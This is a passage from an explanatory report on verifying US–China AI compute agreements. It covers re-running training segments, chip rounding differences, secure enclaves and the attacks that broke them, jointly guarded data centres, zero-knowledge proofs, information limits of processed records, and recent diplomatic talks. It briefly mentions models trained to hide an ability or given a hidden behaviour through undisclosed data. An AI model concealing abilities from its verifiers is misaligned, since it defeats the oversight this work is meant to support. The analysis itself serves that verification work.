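In the test for undeclared data, one segment included either 50% more text from the same source or 5% from a different source. The memorisation scores revealed neither addition, because the verifier cannot test for texts it does not know about. However, the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating the segment confirmed the difference. The scores were enough to distinguish an honest segment from one missing as little as 5% of its declared data.

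Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an opening proposal. The tests can miss small additions of data and small changes to the weights, either of which could give a model a hidden behaviour. The rule about data order does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist until the model produces them. Reinforcement learning is now a widely used and important part of training language models.

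The verifier in this design also sees the operator's data, code and weights, so the operator has to trust it to keep them safe. Between rivals, the tests would have to run in a data centre both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The data centre would need hardware capable of repeating the training. If it didn't have enough, the operator could repeat a segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, until the segments between them were small enough for the data centre to check.

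### Why two honest runs differ

Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them affects the result. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) give an example in a common 16-bit format, whose largest value is 65,504:

- (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the format has no way to represent −65,503, so the chip rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

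Different chips add numbers in different orders, which can change the result. Badash and colleagues report a short calculation that gives 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that chips also divide the work differently because they have different numbers of processing units. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so the differences grow.

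Even the smallest difference between two checkpoints gives them different hashes, so an honest operator's checkpoint will fail to match the one from the repeated run. The hash can still confirm that the operator has supplied the shard its chip logged. To compare that shard with the repeated run, the facility needs the weights themselves and a tolerance. This test is weaker than an exact match because several different checkpoints can fall within the same tolerance, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out.

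One remedy is to force the chip to calculate in a fixed order. Jia and colleagues found that this required much more computation and lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by more than one percentage point. Fixing the order did not reduce the error for ResNet-50, a larger classifier. Badash and colleagues, citing a 2025 system called Verde, write that disabling the responsible hardware features often causes significant slowdowns.

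Srivastava and colleagues instead train with more digits than the finished model needs and round regularly, so two chips usually produce the same rounded number. If a value lies close to the boundary, one chip might round up and the other down, so the operator records its choice and the verifier copies it. Using this method, the researchers reproduced the training of ResNet-50 and GPT-2 exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. Because the results are identical, hash matching works again. If the final hashes differ, the two sides can compare the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 500 checkpoints, this takes about nine comparisons. The drawback is that the operator must store many rounding decisions.

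Badash and colleagues leave the operator's training unchanged. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips multiply matrices and wrote software that imitates the arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Its results were identical to the chips' in all 100,000 random tests on 16-by-16 matrices. The operator only has to reveal which chip it used, so its overhead is close to zero, but the verifier must use a much slower machine. The researchers consider this acceptable because a verifier needs to repeat a computation only once.

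They have not yet built the method into a complete model, so the overhead of checking a real training step is still unmeasured. Similar work is still needed for other operations, such as the attention mechanism in language models, and for chips from other makers, which an agreement between the United States and China would have to cover.

### Models with published checkpoints

Some developers publish their intermediate checkpoints for anyone to study. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, did this for Pythia, a family of language models, and also published the exact order of the training data. The developers of OLMo and Apertus have released intermediate checkpoints too.

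Choi and colleagues used Pythia to check whether their results held for models they had not trained. They found the same memorisation pattern in versions with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger models. This analysis was fully independent because the researchers chose the question and wrote the software. Others can check their answer by running a different test on the same files.

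Developers of closed frontier models would have to give away their main product to publish their checkpoints. They may also have more to hide than EleutherAI, which had little reason to publish a false transcript. Pythia therefore shows how the tests perform on an honest record, but not how they would perform against a state trying to defeat them. The largest of the three versions is also tiny by current standards. Published checkpoints also cannot show that a developer has no secret model.

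Open models, like a public archive of chip telemetry, could still help rivals prepare for an agreement. The rivals could use these models to negotiate a tolerance before either had to disclose anything of its own.

### Three versions of a checkpoint

An operator could hand over the weights, a hash of them, or the result of a test. The recipient has to trust different people and devices in each case.

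| Version | Level | What the recipient can check | Whom or what it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, signed by the chips | 2 (signed readings) | How the model behaves, with any test it likes | The chips' firmware and keys |
| Hash of the weights | None until somebody discloses the weights | Whether weights disclosed later are the same ones | The firmware that made the hash, and whoever later examines the weights |
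| Result of a test run | 4 (verdict) | Nothing in the weights | The facility, its hardware and the test software |

A model's full weights can count as raw data about what the model can do. A developer may have trained the model to hide an ability, but a recipient with its own copy can keep trying new tests for years. The weights are less useful for enforcing a compute threshold because they show the model's size but not how many tokens it was trained on. The verifier also needs the training transcript for that.

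For the third version, Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved. Neither side would see the other's secrets, and a hash could confirm that the tested model is the one the operator uses. They warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and that research on how to test models is still at an early stage.

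The operator could release the model's answers along with the verdict, so that the recipient could grade the answers itself. This would be a reduced record, the third level. But the operator would want to limit the number of answers, to keep a rival from using them to train an imitation of the model.

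## Whom each processing step requires the recipient to trust

Several people and machines work on the record of a model test before a verifier learns the result, and the verifier can check only some of what they did. The same is true of power readings and cluster logs. A record goes through up to six steps, in which somebody measures a signal, signs the readings, filters them, averages them, classifies the result and publishes it.

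| Step | Example | What the recipient can no longer check | Who fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | A chip's own power counter | Whether the reading matches the power the chip drew | The chip vendor, or the sensor's maker and installer if the sensor is outside the chip |
| Sign | A seismic station's signature on each channel | Whether anybody else has a copy of the key | The body that issues the keys |
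| Filter | Current readings without their highest frequencies | Signs of hidden work in the part removed | The author of the filter |
| Average | One power reading a minute for a whole site | The rhythm that separates training from inference | Whoever chose the averaging period |
| Classify telemetry | "Training" or "not training" every 30 seconds | Whether the verdict was right | The author of the classifier, and whoever set its threshold |
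| Classify a checkpoint | A pass or fail after repeating part of a run | Whether the facility ran the right test on the right files | The facility's staff |
| Publish | A cluster trace without the largest training runs | Whether anything relevant is missing | The operator's staff who chose what to release |

The chance that every step was done honestly and correctly falls quickly as more parties are involved. If six parties each have an independent 95% chance of doing their step honestly and correctly, the chance that all six do is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. A national data centre that receives signed seismic waveforms does its own filtering, averaging and classifying, so it depends on others only for the first two steps and for passing on the data. With three parties, the chance is 86%. Assuming independence is generous to AI monitoring, where the operator's own staff might carry out most of the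 steps.

The order of the steps matters too. If a meter signs its readings before anyone filters them, the recipient knows that the full readings are genuine, but the signature won't match the filtered version, so somebody has to show that the filtered version came from the signed one. If the meter signs after filtering, the signature matches what the recipient gets, but it would also match if the filter had removed evidence of a violation.

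An intermediary can therefore harm a recipient by carrying out a step dishonestly, or by carrying it out exactly as agreed and still removing something the recipient needed. Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with dishonest processing, but none of them restores what honest processing removed.

### Secure enclaves with attestation

An enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner look inside. Chip makers sell the feature as "confidential computing". Baker and colleagues explain how two parties who distrust each other could use it:

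1. Both sides read the program in advance and approve it.
2. The operator supplies its secret records, and the verifier can add a secret test of its own.
3. The chip runs the program and releases only the agreed output.
4. The chip signs an attestation that the output came from the approved program.

Keeping the test in step 2 secret is useful because an operator who knew the questions could prepare a model to pass them. But the secrecy also worries the operator, since the test might be a disguised attempt to copy the model. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to something like pass or fail, and having the approved program let the test run the model but not read individual weights.

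Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it for confidential safety tests in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined. A verifier could go further and have each chip sign a certificate for every output, stating which code, data and model produced it. If the chip could start only with approved software, the operator might also be unable to omit certificates.

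The security record of enclaves is poor. Monfared and colleagues list repeated successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's enclaves. Some recovered secrets from traces that a calculation leaves inside the processor, while others disturbed the chip's voltage to cause errors that the attacker could exploit. Other researchers have since broken the protections on Nvidia's chips at low cost. Nvidia also excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its protections are meant to withstand. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly fears hackers and curious staff, but a state that operates its own data centre can take a chip to a laboratory and attack it there.

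Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. They add that chip makers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. The iPhone's record is more encouraging. Defeating its startup protections was common in the early and mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

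On chips that already have the feature, a verifier could start using it quickly. A flaw discovered in the hardware would be expensive, because the maker usually cannot repair it after production and the chips would need to be replaced. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the 20.2 million leading AI chips now in use would cost about $606 billion.

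Even with a perfect enclave, the verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors cannot check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. This would be awkward for the United States and China, since each would have to accept attestations from the other's chip industry. Monfared and colleagues point out that attestation can establish which software is running, but not how much of the chip's capacity that software uses.

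### A data centre that both sides guard

With a mutually trusted data centre, the two sides rely on guards, walls and inspections instead of trusting a chip maker. They build or inspect the facility together so that it can test the operator's records and release only the result.

Baker and colleagues have the verifier provide, protect and run the chips because it fears false results, while the operator, which fears theft, controls everything that leaves. People acting for the operator would manage an outer room around the machines, where they could block cables and radio signals and search departing staff for storage devices. They would also supervise the verifier's staff and check that the screens show only what they should. If the operator knows what the test should produce, it can check the output against that and stop anything extra.

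The computing would be affordable. To repeat 1% of the work of a site with 100,000 chips in constant use, the facility would need about 1,000 chips of the same kind. At $30,000 each, they would cost $30 million, compared with $3 billion for the chips at the site. This estimate excludes the building, guards and security, which are the untested part. Both reports still list such facilities among the things researchers need to design or build.

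Staff remain a weak point, because they can take bribes and nobody can search their memories. Baker and colleagues reply that an operator already accepts this risk from employees in its own data centres. But a foreign government's staff would have stronger motives to steal information, and the facility would hold records from many projects in one place. Harack and colleagues ask whether automated checks would be enough or whether people would have to review ambiguous results. Automation would reduce opportunities for theft but leave the verifier with nobody to investigate unexpected findings.

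The facility's location is also a problem, because a host country that withdrew from the agreement might seize the building and the rival's secrets inside it. Putting the facility in a neutral country would reduce that danger, though both sides would then have to trust that country.

### Processing by both sides

In a simpler approach, each side runs the agreed processing on its own computer. Both machines receive the same signed readings inside the data centre, and the site releases a result only if their outputs match. An operator that tampered with its own machine could not get a false result released unless it also corrupted the verifier's.

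The arrangement can also protect the operator's secrets. The verifier's machine receives the full readings, so it has to stay on site and communicate through a channel the operator controls. Because the operator's machine has calculated the same result, the operator can block any output that contains more than that result. The gateway for network traffic uses optical splitters to make a similar comparison.

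Running the telemetry classifier twice would take little computation, since it only compares a few statistics with thresholds. Repeating 1% of a site's training twice would use 2% of the original computation. The two machines would also have to produce identical or nearly identical results. If a site issues 288 million verdicts a day and rounding changes one in a million, the two sides would have to explain 288 disagreements every day.

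When the machines disagree, at least one is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. If the parties treat every mismatch as a violation, a hostile verifier could program its machine to raise false alarms, but if they ignore mismatches, the operator can cheat whenever it likes. They would need a procedure for settling disputes, such as repeating the calculation on a third machine, which someone would have to supply.

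Neither side can detect an error that both machines share. If both receive readings from the same faulty sensor, both will produce the same wrong answer. Harack and colleagues therefore favour running two mechanisms in parallel, one taking hash commitments from the AI chips and the other from the network equipment. The two rely on different hardware, so a flaw in one would not necessarily affect the other.

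### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust any of the operator's machines. The operator would publish hashes of its training data, settings and final weights, along with a proof that the agreed training program produces those weights from that data and those settings. To make the proof, software translates the training into a huge set of equations that hold only if every calculation was correct. The verifier uses its own computer and software to test those equations at a few random points, while cryptography keeps the numbers in them hidden.

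Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that modern cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without giving away a model's weights or data. This is right in principle, but the proofs are expensive. The figure of 803 seconds for one answer from a model with 13 billion weights gives a sense of the scale. Suppose the proof covers 2,000 tokens. Running the model forward takes about two operations per weight for each token:

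2 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × 2,000 = 5.2 × 10¹³ operations

An H100 at 40% of its rated speed does this in 0.13 seconds, so the proof takes roughly 6,000 times as long as the answer.

If proofs of training had the same overhead, the run with 70 billion weights described earlier, which needs 24,300 chip-days, would take about 146 million chip-days to prove. A site with 100,000 chips would need four years to do this. Random sampling would help less than it does with re-execution. Proving 300 of the 500,000 training steps would still take 3.6 times as many chip-days as the entire run.

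This is only an extrapolation from inference, and a proof system designed for training could do considerably better or worse. Training is also harder to prove because proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while chips train with rounded decimals, so the operator has to either prove each rounding as well or change how it trains.

The proof also doesn't show which chips did the work, or when. An operator could prove a small declared run and train a forbidden model on other machines. It could also start the declared run from weights produced by a secret run, so the starting weights need to follow from an agreed rule. The verifier still has to trust the method used to account for all the chips, the mathematics, and its own software. It can check the result for itself, but it can't run new analyses on the data.

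### What honest processing removes

Information theory sets a limit on all these methods. Let X stand for what the operator did, Y for the raw record of it, and Z for a processed version made from Y alone. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much Y reduces the recipient's uncertainty about X on average. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. The data-processing inequality states that

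I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The proof takes two lines. The information that Y and Z give together can be counted in either order:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z given Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y given Z)

Z was made from Y alone, so it adds no information about X for somebody who already has Y, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

Someone with Y could answer any question that an analyst can answer from Z, by repeating the processing. If an operator filters an already filtered record, the second version cannot support any analysis that the first could not. A processed record may still be more convenient, as the CTBTO's event lists are for most of its members.

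Take a law that limits models to 100 billion weights, and suppose a model has one of eight equally likely sizes: 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 or 1,280 billion. Four are above the limit. It takes three bits to identify the size, since 2³ = 8. The operator could release any of these records:

| Record | Bits revealed about the size | Sizes still possible | Settles compliance? | Other limits it always settles |
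|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact size | 3 | 1 | Yes | All 6 |
| Which pair (10 or 20, 40 or 80, and so on) | 2 | 2 | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Above or below 100 billion | 1 | 4 | Yes | None |
| Smaller or larger member of its pair | 1 | 4 | No | None |

The six other limits are the remaining places where a law could draw a line between neighbouring sizes.

Any record that always lets the recipient determine compliance must reveal at least one bit about the size. The recipient works out whether the size complies from the record, so the record must contain at least as much information about the size as that answer does. The answer divides eight equally likely sizes into two groups of four, so it contains one bit.

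If the record reveals only that bit, it looks the same for all four sizes on each side of the limit. A recipient who suspects the operator measured the size wrongly has no detail to check. If the parties later lower the limit to 30 billion, the old record cannot show whether a model that passed would still pass. A record that identifies the pair can show this, but it reveals a second bit.

One bit is the minimum in this example because the two answers are equally likely. If only the largest of the eight sizes were illegal, a verdict would reveal about 0.54 bits on average. The amount would depend heavily on the verdict, because "not compliant" would reveal the exact size and "compliant" would only rule out the largest.

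### When the secret and the rule are separate

The conflict is much milder if the rule depends on one feature of a record and the secret on another. Suppose the law instead bans training in March, and the operator trains its model in either March or April, with all 16 combinations of size and month equally likely. If all the models take equally long to train, a full record of the hours when the chips were training shows whether the operator complied and reveals nothing about the model's size. The verifier could then have the whole record and analyse it however it liked.

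Larger models tend to take longer, so the timing would reveal something about a model's size. The operator could reduce the leak by releasing only the readings from March. Rescaled telemetry similarly hides how much memory a model uses but preserves the pattern of training over time. The operator can't hide the sensitive information this way under a compute threshold, because the rule limits the size of a training run, which is what the operator wants to hide.

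States can also keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, as Harack and colleagues advise. Inspectors could then measure a data centre's power or traffic without learning about that equipment. This separation does not protect secrets within the data centre.

Delaying disclosure sometimes helps as well. A record of a 90-day training run is less useful to a competitor once the model is on sale, though it is also less useful to a government that wanted warning of the run.

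### When harmless records add up

An operator that releases several records has to consider what they reveal together. In the example with eight sizes, suppose a compliance report shows that the model has more than 100 billion weights. That leaves 160, 320, 640 and 1,280 billion. An electricity contract then rules out the two largest, and an order for memory chips rules out 160 billion. Each document only halves the number of possible sizes, but a rival with all three knows that the model has 320 billion weights.

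Some records reveal information only when combined. For example, an encrypted log and its random key are each meaningless alone, so a state that judges each release by itself would approve both, and the recipient could then read the log.

The War on the Rocks article gives more realistic combinations. Data on chip availability and outages could show how reliable a country's computing base is. Compliance reports, combined with satellite images, hiring, publications and equipment shipments, could indicate when a laboratory will finish a model or how quickly a state could mobilise its chips in a crisis.

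Better analysis adds to the danger of sharing a record. The data-processing inequality limits what anyone could ever learn from the record, but today's analysts may be well below that limit, and future software may get much closer. An operator that hands over detailed current measurements because nobody can yet reconstruct a model from them is betting that nobody will learn how while the information still matters. Verdicts are safer in this respect because a one-bit answer can't reveal more than one bit, however long a rival studies it.

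The verifier benefits from the same progress. For example, an improved classifier could find a violation in last year's telemetry. If the parties destroy records after a year to protect the operator, the verifier can no longer reanalyze them.

### The dispute over transparency and security

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the underlying conflict in their 2020 work on why arms control is so rare. As War on the Rocks summarises it, a state must show its rival enough to judge whether it is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. The conflict is worst when satellites and other outside observation are not enough and inspectors have to enter facilities that do both permitted and forbidden work.

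Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared missile silos with fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain valuable trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system, partly because of these difficulties and partly because of disputes over export controls and defensive research. AI data centres fall between the two, since they are big enough to find but their use is hard to determine from outside.

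The War on the Rocks article, published in August 2026, argues that AI makes the conflict harder to resolve because attempts to solve one problem can make another worse. More monitoring exposes more secrets. Filters protect the secrets but leave doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents can use to demand more monitoring. Better AI helps the verifier find violations, but also learn things it was not supposed to know.

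No instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check compliance with a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. There were other disagreements, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have required inspections.

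Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe an ideal form of computing that would resolve the conflict completely by showing that all of an operator's work had followed the rules without leaking any private information. They accept that no real system will be perfect, but think that enclaves, or network devices combined with a neutral data centre, could come close. They judge that compliance with rules for computation in data centres is not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

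As the example of the eight sizes suggests, even the ideal system has to disclose whether the operator complied. If it discloses only that, other states have nothing to reanalyse. Harack and colleagues can therefore be right that states could verify such an agreement, even if no state can study the evidence independently. Whether governments would accept this probably depends on how much they trust the system and what they would do if it reported a violation.

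Baker and colleagues rely on many separate sources of evidence. They found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified in their six layers, but they expect that determined states could defeat the layers based on chips and attached devices until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would need less preparation. A leaked document or an employee's testimony also gives a government something to investigate for itself, although the source may be lying or mistaken.

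In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draw on past cooperation to explore how far the US and China could work together on verification. They consider how to turn broad policy goals into specific, checkable claims, and discuss oversight, proofs and infrastructure as three complementary ways to check them. They stress that the methods vary in maturity and call for research that both countries can trust. Joint research would help because a filter or classifier that both sides wrote and attacked together requires less trust in its authors.

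These positions are closer than they first appear. War on the Rocks doubts that anyone can separate evidence of compliance from secrets when facing a hostile state, and the Oxford and RAND reports acknowledge that nobody has yet built a system that does. They disagree mainly about how far engineering can reduce the sensitive information that transparency reveals. The inequality shows that this amount cannot fall to zero, but not that it must be too high. Revealing one bit about a model's size could be worthwhile if it prevented a dangerous race.

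### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but apparently not about exchanging monitoring data. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that a new dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which they promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

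In a speech reported on 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that this work had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. The incident channel would let each side warn the other promptly. Such a warning is a conclusion the sender chooses to share, so the recipient would have to trust it or look for evidence elsewhere.

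Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The next day Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The published accounts of the speech and the summit do not mention telemetry, logs or any other monitoring records.

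Trade policy makes such an exchange seem less likely for now. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chip telemetry from Chinese sites would show American officials how many chips China has, what types they are and how well Chinese-designed chips perform. They could use these records to check compliance with an AI agreement and to decide which chips to restrict next.

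IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. The two sides could start with the proposed archive of telemetry from publicly funded computing centres, which would reveal little.
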